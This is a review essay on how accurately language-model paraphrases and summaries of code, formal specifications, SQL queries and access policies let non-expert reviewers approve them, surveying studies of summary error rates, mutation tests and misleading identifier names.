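# How faithfully language models paraphrase formal rules, code and policies for human approval

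## What a reviewer approves when reading a paraphrase

Computer systems run on formal text such as program code, database queries, access policies and configuration files. Someone usually has to approve this text before it takes effect, often by reading an English account of what it does. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write a good deal of the formal text, as well as the English accounts. Many reviewers have little besides the English account to rely on. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 63% of the people who build software by describing it to a model are not programmers. Reviewers who can read code may not keep up either, because models produce it faster than people can review it (Lahiri, *Intent Formalization*, 2026).

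Approval based on a paraphrase involves three texts. The *requirement* is what the person wanted, usually in ordinary language. The *artifact* is the formal text that will take effect on approval. The *paraphrase* is an English account of what the artifact does. A *summary* is a paraphrase that deliberately leaves out detail.

Suppose a company's finance manager asks for a rule about invoices. The resulting rule, written in a policy language, lets accountants and auditors read invoices if they have passed a second login check, such as entering a code from a phone. At this company, 8 of the 10 accountants and 3 of the 5 auditors have passed the check, so the rule admits 11 people. The manager will probably read only a sentence or two of English, and never the policy language or a list of the 11 names.

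### Two comparisons

A manager should approve a rule only if it matches the original request. A manager who cannot read the policy language cannot check this directly, or check whether the English paraphrase matches the rule. They can instead compare the paraphrase with the request and approve if the two agree. If the paraphrase is accurate, the rule then matches the request too; otherwise, the approval gives no information about the rule.

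Suppose the manager had made a narrower request, that only accountants who have passed the second login check may read invoices. The rule is then wrong, because it also admits auditors. Given the faithful paraphrase, "accountants and auditors who have passed the second login check may read invoices", the manager sees that auditors are included and refuses. But if the model writes the paraphrase with the request in view, it might produce "accountants who have passed the second login check may read invoices", which repeats the request almost word for word. The manager approves, and three auditors can read the invoices. This is a *wrongful approval*, in which a reviewer accepts an artifact that does not meet the requirement. The same paraphrase would have reassured the manager just as much if the rule had let everyone in the building read invoices.

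Formal verification, in which software proves that a program meets a specification, is of limited help here because somebody still has to approve the specification. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to sort a list, with a specification that requires the output to be in increasing order. A program that sorts the list passes verification, but so does one that ignores its input and returns an empty list, because an empty list has nothing out of order. In the paper's test set, all 182 faulty pairings of a requirement with a specification in the language Dafny pass the verifier. An earlier paper, *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), describes a scheme that compares code, an English description and formal annotations pair by pair. Proof software could check the code against the annotations, but every check that involved the English relied on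 GPT-4 at some step.

Yuan and colleagues examined how often a faithful English account of a program reveals its bugs. They gave 148 hard Python tasks to two models and turned each resulting program into structured English, mostly by fixed rules. Two experienced programmers then judged, for each bug, whether a reader could recognise the wrong behaviour from the English. They decided that a reader could for 156 of the 191 bugs in code from DeepSeek V4 Flash and 169 of the 203 in code from Claude Opus 4.7. Most of the other bugs were faults such as a wrong library call, which English can describe accurately without a lay reader noticing the error. These figures do not measure approval decisions. The programmers had the error messages and the tests, and a reviewer who does not know that there is a bug will presumably catch fewer.

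An omission in the artifact is especially easy to miss. Lahiri describes a specification, written by GPT-4, for a function that finds the common elements of two lists. It requires everything in the result to appear in both lists, and nothing to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty list always satisfies it because it doesn't require the result to contain *all* the common elements. An accurate English paraphrase would give a reviewer enough information to judge the specification correctly, but it would contain no error to alert them, so they would still have to notice the missing requirement themselves.

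### Where the echo comes from

Amster and colleagues measured how a model's description of a formal specification changes when the model can see the original requirement. In their tool, one model describes the specification in English without seeing the requirement, and a second model, the *model judge*, decides whether the description matches the requirement. When the describing model could also see the requirement, the share of faulty specifications that the judge caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points, depending on the formal language. The share of correct ones it accepted held steady or rose, as one would expect if the descriptions had drifted towards the requirement. Because the judge was a model, the size of the drop may not carry over to human reviewers.

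Even when the requirement is hidden, names in the code can hint at it. A programmer who wants to remove duplicates will call the function `remove_duplicates`, even if the code does something else. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) replaced the meaningful names in Python classes without changing the code's behaviour. A model judge's score for GPT-4o's summaries of whole classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, and the score for DeepSeek V3's summaries fell by 11 points. Scores changed little for short competition programs, where most names are single letters anyway. These models are now old, and missing the gist of a program is a different failure from misreporting a bug in it. Still, if a model gets the gist from the names, a misleading name is likely to make its summary wrong.

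The prompt also affects whether a model describes what code does or what it was meant to do. In *Seeking Specifications*, Granberry, Ahrendt and Johansson (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 a faulty palindrome test that began its comparison one place past the last letter. With no instruction about bugs, the model identified the mistake and specified the function as written. When asked for the intended behaviour, it specified a correct palindrome test. These outputs were formal specifications, but an English paraphrase can also describe either the actual or the intended behaviour, and a reviewer who receives the intended version is reading a description that does not match the code.

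### Counting the cases

We can make this precise by treating each text as a set of cases. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for specifications. A formula stands for the set of input–output pairs it permits, a requirement stands for the set the user intends, and the two agree when the sets are equal. To extend this to paraphrases, let A be the set of cases the artifact admits and P the set a reader would take the paraphrase to cover. In the invoice example, a case is a person, and A has 11 members.

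A paraphrase is *exact* when P and A are the same set. It is *under-specified* when it leaves out a condition, so that P contains all of A and more besides. It is *over-specified* when it adds a condition, so that P is only a part of A. It can also be doubly wrong, with some cases in P that are not in A and some in A that are not in P. (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, use the same four categories in an experiment with programmers.)

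| Paraphrase of the invoice rule | People covered | Covered, though the rule shuts them out | Left out, though the rule lets them in | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants and auditors who passed the check may read invoices | 11 | 0 | 0 | exact |
| Accountants and auditors may read invoices | 15 | 4 | 0 | under-specified |
| Accountants who passed the check may read invoices | 8 | 0 | 3 | over-specified |
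| Accountants may read invoices | 10 | 2 | 3 | doubly wrong |

The main risk for a reviewer worried about access is that the rule lets in people whom the paraphrase leaves out. The under-specified paraphrase overstates the access, so a manager who insists on the login check will refuse a good rule. This wastes time but lets nobody in. A manager who wanted all 15 people to have access will approve the rule, and four of them will be locked out. The over-specified paraphrase leaves out three auditors, so a manager who would have refused them won't know to object. "Accountants may read invoices" leaves out the same three and also wrongly makes the rule seem lax about the login check, so a careful manager might reject it for that reason.

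This is counterintuitive, because "under-specified" sounds like the more careless error. It also reverses when the paraphrase describes a prohibition. If a rule stops contractors from reading invoices outside office hours, the paraphrase "contractors may not read invoices" drops a condition, so it describes too many cases as refused and hides the access that contractors have during office hours.

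A single similarity score doesn't show whether a paraphrase overstates or understates access. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, score a simplified description of a policy by dividing the number of cases it shares with the exact description by the number covered by either. On the invoice rule, leaving out the login check scores 11/15 and leaving out the auditors scores 8/11. Both round to 0.73, but only the paraphrase without the auditors omits access that the rule grants. Vatsa and colleagues do record the direction when they compare two policies, which they classify as equal, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable. The table uses the same four relations.

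The literature also uses the words *sound* and *complete* for these relations, but inconsistently. Dai and colleagues call a specification sound if it permits only intended behaviour and complete if it permits all intended behaviour. Lahiri reverses the terms, calling a specification sound if it rejects nothing correct and complete if it rejects what is incorrect.

### What a case is for each kind of artifact

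Most artifacts apply to things other than people. For a *function*, a named piece of code that turns inputs into an output, a case is an input together with its output. The text to be approved may instead be a *formal specification*, which states in a logical language what a program or system must guarantee. The specification for a single function is often a *postcondition*, a formal statement of what must be true when the function returns.

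A *code change* is a set of lines to add to and delete from an existing program, so the relevant cases are those where the new version behaves differently from the old. An *SQL query* selects the rows of a database that meet certain conditions, and each row is a case. Small errors at the boundary of a condition matter. For example, *SpotIt* (2025) includes a question about transactions after 1 January 2012 whose reference query also returned those made on that day. *Temporal logic* expresses how a system must behave over time, such as that an alarm must stay on until somebody resets it. Each case is a whole sequence of events. A *theorem statement* in a language such as Lean is a mathematical claim exact enough for a computer to check its proof, and its cases are the numbers or other objects the claim is about.

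An *access policy* determines who may do what to which resources, and a case is a request. Even a short policy can be intricate. Vatsa and colleagues explain that in the policy language of Amazon's cloud service, a request succeeds only if at least one statement allows it and none denies it. An accurate paraphrase of one statement may therefore mislead a reviewer about the whole policy. Conditions are also easily lost. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) notes that a flat list of rules has no place for a condition such as "after registration closes".

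### What a summary can afford to leave out

So far, the invoice example has covered only who gets access. A real rule would also specify whether people can download invoices or only view them, how far back the archive goes, and whether the system logs each viewing. A summary would have to leave some of these details out.

Requirements have the same gaps. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) considers the request "create a file at /some/path" for Ansible, a language for configuring computers remotely. The request doesn't specify the file's contents, its owner or who may open it. The code has to determine these somehow, and a paraphrase no more detailed than the request will omit those choices.

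Readers often don't mind such an omission, but it hides the error in another example from Councilman and colleagues. They asked six models for code to copy a file from /path/a to /path/b, meaning a copy within the remote machine. All six wrote code that sends the file from the controlling machine to the remote one. The natural paraphrase, "copies /path/a to /path/b", is true of that code, but it repeats the request and so conceals the misunderstanding. P is the set of cases that the *reader* takes the sentence to cover. For the person who made the request, P therefore includes copies within the remote machine, which the code doesn't make, and excludes transfers from the controlling machine, which it does make. Lahiri's example of a request to "remove duplicates" from a list has the same problem. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one programmer will want 1, 2, 3, 4 back and another will want 1, 3, 4. Both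 will accept "removes duplicates" as a description of the code, and they will learn which result it gives only when they run it.

A *faithful* paraphrase is true of the artifact and omits nothing that would change the reviewer's decision. The standard therefore depends on the decision, and it can be very demanding. *VeriLadder* (2026) produces descriptions of electronic circuits from which an engineer could rebuild the circuit, so every rule, constant, priority and timing property counts. A model has to list these facts and point to the exact words of the paraphrase that state each one, and a program checks the result. A typical paraphrase still changes 81% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the text it restates.

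The finance manager needs far less than that. "Accountants and auditors who have passed the second login check may read invoices" is enough for a manager who only cares who can see them. A data protection officer might refuse to approve the same rule on learning that those 11 people can also download the full archive. For that officer the sentence is true but not faithful, because it omits the download permission. A researcher who wants to count harmful omissions therefore has to specify which decision the summary is for. Otherwise two careful raters can correctly reach different judgments about the same summary.

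Councilman and colleagues propose that software identify choices in the program that go beyond the request, such as installing an extra package or assuming that a user account already exists, and put them to the user in plain terms. They would not ask users for longer requests, because users would have to foresee details they do not know exist.

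## How often experts find errors in generated summaries

The simplest way to check whether a paraphrase is faithful is to have someone who can read the artifact compare the two. Researchers have done this by hand for code comments, notes on code changes, answers to programmers' questions and descriptions of database queries. They counted errors in the text but did not examine whether any error led someone to approve something wrong.

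Counts of errors in generated summaries were rare until recently. Researchers who built tools for writing code comments usually scored a comment by its word overlap with one written by a programmer, or asked people to rate its accuracy on a scale. In *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024) objected to both methods, because changing one word can make a comment false while barely affecting the overlap, and because it is hard to say what an average rating of 3.41 means for someone who relies on the comments. They counted a comment as inaccurate if it contained any false statement about the code's behavior or purpose.

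Researchers took 180 methods (functions that belong to a class) from open-source Java projects, removed the comments, and had three models write new ones, 540 in all. One researcher compared each new comment with the code, any other methods the code called, and the programmer's original comment. A second researcher labelled some of the new comments independently, and the first researcher's labels matched the ones they finally agreed on in 87% of those cases. At least half of the comments by StarCoder, an open model, contained an error, as did at least a third of GPT-3's and a fifth of GPT-4's.

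These models are now several generations old. The sample was also atypical, since Kang and colleagues picked the methods with the longest original comments, partly because detailed comments make checking easier. Such methods probably have more behaviour that a summary can get wrong. The models also saw each method without the rest of the project.

### What the errors look like

Kang and colleagues sorted GPT-3's errors into four types, which they named after the apparent cause:

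- *Hallucinating intent* means misstating how the programmer meant people to use the code. For a method that sets how an archive compresses its contents, GPT-3 wrote that any option on a certain list would do. The programmer's own comment says that the program supports only four of them. The code doesn't show this restriction, so a model that sees only the code can hardly be expected to know it.
- *Hallucinating reference* means pointing to something that doesn't exist, such as an `addOption` method that is nowhere in the relevant classes.
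- *Lacking code context* means misdescribing what happens in other code that the method uses. GPT-3 wrote that a returned object records where an expression starts and ends in the source file, but the object has no fields for this.
- *Code mischaracterization* means misreading what is in plain view. One function does a calculation with the Gamma distribution, which has a "shape parameter" that must be positive. If it isn't, the code returns "not a number", a special value for undefined results. GPT-3 wrote that the function throws an exception, which would interrupt the program and report an error.

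A programmer who believes the Gamma comment will write code to handle an exception that is never thrown, and the undefined value will pass into later calculations. Errors of context and misreadings were more common. They are also the types that running the code can expose, and Kang and colleagues tried this next.

In *ReFEree*, Bae, Na and colleagues (2026) looked at longer summaries. They chose 100 Python and Java functions that depend on other parts of their projects, and had Qwen-Coder, CodeLlama and GPT-4 summarise each one. Three people then read all 300 summaries and marked the factual errors. Of these errors, 35% were wrong accounts of what the code does, and 33% were "irrelevant context", mostly claims about purpose or use that the code does not support. Another 15% were wrong data types, 14% were wrong names, and the rest were minor faults such as repetition. These percentages are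 shares of the errors, so we can't tell from them how many of the summaries were wrong.

An unsupported claim about a rule's purpose could easily change someone's decision, whereas a wrong variable name seldom will. If the account of the invoice rule added that the rule "meets the company's audit requirements", the finance manager might approve it for that reason, even though nothing in the rule is relevant to the claim.

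The causes of errors are harder to establish than their types. In *ETF*, Maharaj, Munigala and colleagues (2024) attributed 52.1% of the errors in a set of Java summaries to complicated code, such as an `if` condition with many parts, and another 13.2% to misleading names. In one example, a method called `getJobID` takes the name of a job and always returns −1, but Granite-20B described it as connecting to a database and looking up the job's number. In another example, Llama3-70B described the format of an input incorrectly, apparently because it relied on a leftover comment in the code. The annotators found it difficult to separate misleading names from gaps in a model's knowledge, because a model that doesn't know what a function does has to rely mostly on its name.

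### Counting statements or counting summaries

The error rate depends on whether one counts individual descriptions or whole summaries. The dataset from Maharaj and colleagues contains 411 summaries written by seven open models, and the errors in them occurred naturally. Annotators with several years of Java experience checked 9,933 descriptions of individual code elements, such as a variable or a function. They found that 3.05% of the descriptions were wrong, but 31.63% of the summaries contained at least one wrong description.

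The error rate per description does not determine the share of summaries that contain an error. If each description has a chance p of being wrong, independently of the others, a summary with n descriptions contains an error with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With n at about 24 and an error rate of 3.05%, 52% of the summaries would contain an error. The actual figure is much lower because the errors cluster. The 303 wrong descriptions were in 130 summaries, an average of more than two per flawed summary. A reader who finds one mistake therefore has some reason to distrust the rest of that summary.

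In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) found the same gap with a much more recent model. A person had used 678 instructions to direct Anthropic's Claude in writing a 21,000-line program for recovering data formats from Apple software. Leith broke Claude's responses into separate statements and had two models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, check them against the code and project records. Leith also reports that a human check of 400 verdicts agreed with the models 93% to 98% of the time, depending on the kind of statement.

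Single facts, such as the number of tests that passed, were accurate 94.3% of the time. Explanations of how existing code works, the closest thing in this study to a paraphrase, were accurate 91.1% of the time according to one model judge and 89.5% according to the other. But 21.6% to 23.0% of responses contained at least one error, even excluding proposed fixes. Leith checked only the parts of a response that a reader is most likely to notice, such as conclusions, bold text and summary tables, so the remaining text may contain other errors.

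This share is similar to GPT-4's one-fifth from two years earlier, but the two are not directly comparable. Each GPT-4 comment described one method, whereas each Claude response contained about ten prominent statements about a large and unusual program. A model could have become far more accurate per statement and still produce a similar share of flawed responses.

Leith's study covers a single project, and reverse engineering is difficult. But it comes closer than the other studies to someone approving code without reading it, because Claude wrote both the code and the account of it, and the person directing the project wrote none of the code.

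For a reviewer making one decision, the figure for whole summaries is usually the more useful of the two, since a single false sentence can mislead. But it isn't the chance that the reviewer will be misled, because many false sentences will be irrelevant to the decision.

### Notes on code changes and answers to questions

Programmers attach a short note called a *commit message* to each set of changes they save, and a reviewer may well read it before the changes themselves. In *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*, Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025) gave three open models further training on writing these messages, then had them write messages for 268 changes. The largest model had about 8 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. The researchers counted a message as a *hallucination* if it contradicted the change, contradicted itself, merely copied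 the input or didn't serve the purpose of a commit message. The rate was 14.2% for Qwen2.5, 19.5% for CCT5 and 21.6% for Llama 3.1.

One message described a fix to a recovery procedure "for protocol version 3", but the line of code the change added applied only to versions below 3. The message and the code therefore had no version in common. Yet the message had the right subject and the right number, so a reviewer who skimmed both would probably miss the error.

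The annotators could not judge between 5.6% and 16.4% of the messages, depending on the model, because they didn't know enough about the project. If all of Qwen2.5's undecided messages were wrong, its hallucination rate would rise from 14.2% to 29.5%. Another 7.1% to 15.7% of messages were too vague to tell a reader anything useful, but these did not count as hallucinations.

The two annotators, both experienced, also disagreed a good deal at first about whether a commit message was wrong. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.30 in a first trial round and 0.38 in a second. It rose to 0.96 after they discussed their disagreements and settled on common rules. Other annotators might have settled on different rules and found a different error rate.

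Liu and colleagues report much higher rates, 42.8% to 47.0%, for code review comments written by a model. These rates are weak evidence about paraphrases, because a review comment is supposed to find fault with a change, and the annotators marked it as a hallucination if it only described the change. Such comments accounted for more than a third of the hallucinations for Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5.

A reviewer can also ask a model about the code directly. For *RubberDuckBench*, Mohammed, Ayad and colleagues (2026) collected 15 such questions from discussions of real code changes and asked 20 models each one three times. One question asks whether it matters that a programmer looked up a table entry in C++ with the function `at` instead of square brackets. It does, because square brackets can add a missing entry to the table, so C++ does not allow them in a function declared not to change the table.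 For full marks, an answer also has to mention that this program never looks up a missing entry. The marking schemes took an average of 12 hours of work each, and three of the authors applied them by hand with almost perfect agreement.

On average, the models gave false or invented information in response to 58.3% of the questions. Grok 4 had the lowest rate, at 40%, while OpenAI's o3 reached 67% despite being one of the better models overall. No model answered more than two questions completely correctly on all three attempts.

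These percentages are very rough because they come from only 15 questions. Grok 4's 40% is 6 out of 15, with a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 64%. The authors also deliberately chose hard questions, keeping only those that required reasoning about how the code behaves. A routine summary would presumably contain fewer errors. But reviewers really asked these questions, and reviewers are most likely to need help with the hard parts.

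The marking schemes deducted points for incorrect information and fewer points for leaving out relevant information. DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 70B were among the models that hallucinated least, on 7 questions each, but their overall scores were low, mainly because they left things out. A model can avoid false statements by saying less, so counting only false statements favors models that omit information.

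### Descriptions of database queries

Wenz, Bouattour and colleagues (2025), in *BenchPress*, asked 18 people to describe the same 30 SQL queries in English. One group had only the database's documentation and logs. Another could also use a chatbot such as ChatGPT. The third used BenchPress, a tool that finds the relevant tables and similar past queries, then offers four draft descriptions for the person to choose from and edit. No group's descriptions came from a model alone, so the experiment doesn't measure how accurate a model would be on its own.

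The researchers then checked by hand whether each description clearly conveyed the main parts of the query, such as the columns it selects, the calculations it makes, and how it groups or sorts the results. A description could therefore lose marks for an omission.

| Source of the queries | Person alone | Person with a chatbot | Person with BenchPress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird, a public test set | 87.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
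| Beaver, from private databases | 60.1% | 66.2% | 86.1% |
| Both together | 73.9% | 83.1% | 93.0% |

A chatbot seemed to solve the problem for the public queries but not for the private ones, which are much longer and depend on local knowledge. In one university database, a table called `ACADEMIC_TERMS_ALL` contains past and present terms, while `ACADEMIC_TERMS` contains only the current one. The description "Lists the academic terms" would fit a query on either table, so it is useless to someone who knows the database, though it would sound complete to anyone else. BenchPress helped by showing people how earlier queries had used the same columns.

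The people working alone did worst on both sets and took about three hours, compared with about half an hour for the other groups. Each group had only around six people, so the exact differences may not be reliable, and fatigue may have contributed to them. Still, this is the only one of these studies with a human baseline, which is useful for judging model error rates. A reviewer who relied on a hurried colleague instead of a model with a 20% error rate might do no better.

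Wenz and colleagues also tested how much of each query the English descriptions preserved. They had a model rebuild the SQL from the descriptions alone and graded the result from 1 (the query doesn't run) to 5 (it matches the original completely). The BenchPress descriptions produced the largest share of 5s. Descriptions from the other two groups more often produced a 4, typically because they left out the row order or some other detail.

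Rebuilding is a good way to find omissions, but it doesn't show whether they matter. Leaving out how the rows are sorted doesn't matter to someone checking whether a query exposes salaries, but it could hide a serious mistake in a query that is supposed to return the ten largest debts. The test can also be wrong, because the model doing the rebuilding may misread a good description or correctly guess something that a poor one left out.

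### Why the rates cannot be pooled

| Study | Text checked | Share with an error | Do omissions count as errors? | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Comment on one method | At least a fifth to a half of comments | No | StarCoder, GPT-3, GPT-4 |
| Maharaj and colleagues | Detailed summary of one method | 3.05% of descriptions, 31.63% of summaries | No | Seven open models |
| Liu and colleagues | Commit message | 14.2–21.6% of messages | No, but vague messages have their own category | Three small open models |
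| Mohammed and colleagues | Answer to a hard question | 58.3% of questions | Scored separately | 20 models, mostly from 2025 |
| Leith | Responses during a project | About 6% of facts, 9–11% of explanations, 21.6–23.0% of responses | No | Claude, 2026 |

An average of these figures would not describe anything. The units differ, as do the lengths of the texts, and a longer text has more chances to go wrong. Length is not the whole story, though. In the dataset from Maharaj and colleagues, Granite-20B's summaries were less than half as long as Llama3-70B's, yet 19.6% of the code elements they mentioned had no match in the code, against 8.7% for Llama3-70B. (Not all of these are errors, because the matching could fail when a model merely wrote a name differently.)

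The treatment of omissions is a bigger problem for anyone interested in approvals. A rater looking only for false statements would pass the over-specified account of the invoice rule, which leaves out the auditors, because everything in it is true. Most of these studies would miss many errors of that kind, and Bae and colleagues say that they leave completeness aside. The published rates may therefore underestimate how often summaries are unfaithful, though they may also overestimate it by counting false details that would not change anyone's decision. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

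The figures also come almost entirely from English. Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, had people label 12,500 generated comments in English, Dutch, Greek, Polish and Chinese. Language errors were up to 15.1 times as frequent outside English, and errors of meaning rose less. The rise in errors of meaning may be more worrying for approvals, because readers can at least tell from a clumsy sentence that something is wrong. The five models were small and fairly old, so the gap could be narrower for current ones.

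Some published collections of summaries don't show how often errors occur naturally. Besides the 300 ordinary summaries, Bae and colleagues built a test set for their automatic scorer from 2,055 functions. Ordinary summaries contained too few errors to test the scorer properly, so the researchers instructed ChatGPT to put at least one false sentence in every summary. The error rate in that set therefore reflects those instructions.

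Larger and more uniform studies would help, but checking by hand is slow. The annotators who worked with Maharaj and colleagues often needed 30 minutes or more for one summary, so the researchers cut the dataset to about a tenth of its planned size. Model judges can be less reliable than people. The one Mohammed and colleagues tried had a reliability score of 0.709, compared with 0.991 for the human markers, and some of its marks were off by more than 20%. Katzy and colleagues found that model judges agreed with people better than any other automatic method did, but still missed important errors of meaning.

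## Tests that alter or run the code behind a summary

Having experts check summaries against code is slow, and the experts sometimes disagree. Several groups have instead tested summaries by changing the code, so that they know in advance what an accurate summary should reflect, or by running the code to see what it does. These groups measured errors in the summaries, but none asked anyone to approve or reject code.

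### Changing the code to see whether the summary changes

A *mutation* is a small deliberate change to a program. Software testers normally make such changes to find out whether their tests notice them. Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, used mutations to test summaries instead:

1. A model summarises the original code. The prompt is "Explain the following code snippet in plain English."
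2. The researchers change one thing. They delete, repeat or move a statement, alter a value, or swap an operator such as `<` for `>`, which affects a decision or a calculation.
3. The model summarises the altered code in a new session, with no record of the first summary.
4. A person compares the two summaries and judges whether they reveal the change.

In one program, a function called `get_min` returns the first element of a *heap*, a list arranged so that the smallest element always comes first. The researchers made it return the last element instead. For a heap containing 1, 4, 2 and 9, the original returns 1 and the altered version returns 9. GPT-4 gave both the same description: "This method returns the smallest element in the heap".

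The first experiment used 324 mutations of 12 Python programs, which GPT-4 had written with some manual editing. GPT-4's summaries revealed 76.5% of the changes in single-function programs, 33.3% in programs with one class, 28.4% in programs with several classes and 17.3% in multi-threaded programs, which run several sequences of instructions at once. Neither the kind of change nor its position in the program made a significant difference. Program length did matter, and complex programs tend to be longer, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline comes from complexity itself.

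The second experiment used 50 short programs written by people, with one mutation of each kind per program. Khatib and colleagues gave these 150 mutants to GPT-4 and the newer GPT-5.2.

| Kind of change | Revealed by GPT-4's summaries | Revealed by GPT-5.2's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | 46.0% | 76.0% |
| Decision | 44.0% | 88.0% |
| Value | 58.0% | 92.0% |
| All | 49.3% | 85.3% |

GPT-5.2 missed 22 of the 150, about one in seven. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 21%. Most of these programs consist of a single function, the easiest category for GPT-4, and the researchers did not test GPT-5.2 on the multi-threaded programs. One person judged all 300 results from both models, so the improvement is more certain than either percentage.

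A reviewer may miss a change even when the summaries reveal it, because the reviewer sees only one summary, while the rater had both side by side. For example, the researchers altered a sorting function so that it skipped two-element lists, and GPT-4 accurately reported that the function first checks whether the list's length is greater than 2. A rater who has just read "greater than 1" in the other summary will spot the difference, but a finance manager won't know that 2 is wrong.

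An explicit warning helps much more than a description of the altered behaviour alone. In just over 48% of the cases GPT-5.2 detected, its summary used words such as "bug", "incorrect" or "will crash". So roughly 60 of the 150 summaries contained a warning, about 65 described the altered behaviour without one, and 22 did not reveal it. The test did not measure how often the model gives false warnings about correct code, which a reviewer would also need to know.

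Every mutant had a change in behaviour by design, so the one-in-seven figure estimates how often a summary fails to reveal an existing fault, not how often ordinary summaries are wrong. If one function in ten had such a fault, about 15 in every 1,000 would have one that the summary didn't reveal. Real faults may be easier or harder to describe, because the researchers did not try to imitate typical bugs.

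### False statements and missing details

When a summary misses a mutation, it sometimes makes a false statement about the altered code. In a program for merge sort, a standard way of sorting a list, the researchers deleted the line that moves a counter forward, and GPT-4 still wrote that the counter moves forward. In another program they replaced a division with a multiplication, and GPT-4 still described a division. In both cases it described the usual algorithm instead of the code it had been given.

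Other summaries leave out the detail that changed. Khatib and colleagues describe a function that finds an item's group by following links to the group's "root". They altered the function so that it reached the root but returned nothing. GPT-4's summaries of both versions described how the function finds the root but not what it returns.

The researchers count this as a missing detail, but most readers would assume that a function which "finds the root" also returns it, so for them the summary is false. Readers make many such assumptions from a general statement of purpose, and a bug can make any of them wrong, so a summary can be false even if it avoids detail.

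A missing detail is a fault only if it would change the reviewer's decision, as the omitted download permission would for the data protection officer. The mutation test records a miss whether or not the detail would change the decision, so its score overstates the number of false statements and includes some omissions that a good summary should make.

*Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment* (Erata, Zhou and Huan, 2026) counts contradictions and gaps separately. The study tested English requirements documents for 15 programs in a credit-card system, all written in COBOL, an old business language. A model read the code and wrote questions, such as which discount applies to an order of exactly 1,000, along with reference answers. In a second call, the model answered each question from the English document alone, and in a third it compared the two answers. The result was a *contradiction*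 if the document's answer conflicted with the reference answer, or a *gap* if the document didn't give enough information to answer.

Of 911 questions, 120 exposed a contradiction and 256 exposed a gap. The difference was larger for the official, human-written documentation of the Redis database, where 600 questions exposed 13 contradictions and 242 gaps. Some of those gaps were deliberate, because the documentation was not meant to cover everything.

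Erata and colleagues avoid counting harmless omissions by limiting the questions to behaviour observable from outside the program, such as what users see, changes to stored business data, and exchanges with other systems. Internal workings count only if they affect one of these. The rule is sensible for approvals too, but it was hard to apply. Three specialists reviewed 24 of the questions, and a majority of the specialists dismissed 8 as technical noise.

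The counts are also approximate because models made the comparisons. An expert checked 120 verdicts on the original documents against the code and found 93 correct.

### Following names instead of behaviour

GPT-4 may have called the last element "smallest" because the function's name is `get_min`. If researchers change only the names in a program, an accurate description of what the code does should stay the same apart from those names.

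In the experiment by Le and colleagues, summaries scored much lower when the names in the code were replaced with meaningless ones, but the lower-scoring summaries were not necessarily false. When GPT-4o summarised a Minesweeper program with its original names, it recognised the game and explained how to win. With meaningless names, it described the code line by line, as updates to a grid and its neighbouring cells. Even if that description was accurate, it didn't explain what the program was for.

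Misleading names are more dangerous. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) replaced the names in one program with names from an unrelated program. It then showed a model the altered code with descriptions of both programs and asked which description fitted the code.

| Model | Original names | Meaningless names | Names from another program |
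|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

Three of the four models chose correctly almost every time without useful names, so the code alone gave them enough information. When the names suggested the wrong program, these models chose wrongly between a fifth and just over a quarter of the time. The effect on their summaries was milder. The wording moved towards the description of the program the names suggested but stayed closer to the description of the right one.

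These models are old, and few programmers would use one program's names throughout another. Bad names also seem to matter less when the answer is clear from the surrounding code. Shen and colleagues asked three models for the data type of a variable whose type was clear from the nearby code, and changed only that variable's name. Accuracy rose or fell by at most about three percentage points, and none of the differences from the original names was significant.

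A model can be confident in an answer that is wrong. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026), which tested models that reason before they answer, reports that misleading names led to more high-confidence errors.

Other text inside a program can mislead in the same way. In one mutation test, a function printed each customer's name and wallet balance. The researchers made it print the contents of the shopping cart instead of the balance, but left the label "Wallet:" unchanged. GPT-4 still described a list of wallet balances. If a programmer changes what a function does but forgets to update its label or name, a reviewer who reads only the summary may see a description of the old behaviour.

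### Rebuilding the code from its summary

Wenz and colleagues had a model rebuild database queries from their descriptions. Other researchers do the same with code, then run the original and the rebuilt version. If the two behave differently, the English description may have lost part of what the code does. *Round-Trip Mutation Testing* (2026) uses these losses to create mutants, which are altered versions of a program, by translating code into English and back.

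The most revealing results for approvals come from *Code Summaries as Diagnostic Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (Twist and Zhang, 2025), which used 164 short Python functions, each with an inserted bug. Eight models summarised the faulty code. Each model then wrote a new function from its own summary, without seeing the original code.

When models were simply asked for a summary, the new function passed every test in 26% to 45% of cases, depending on the model. This is a success for repair but a bad sign for a reviewer, who would be approving the faulty code, because the bug disappeared somewhere between that code and the new function. Some summaries presumably described what the function was meant to do. Others may have been so vague that the model filled in the correct behaviour, helped by the function's name, which it was also given.

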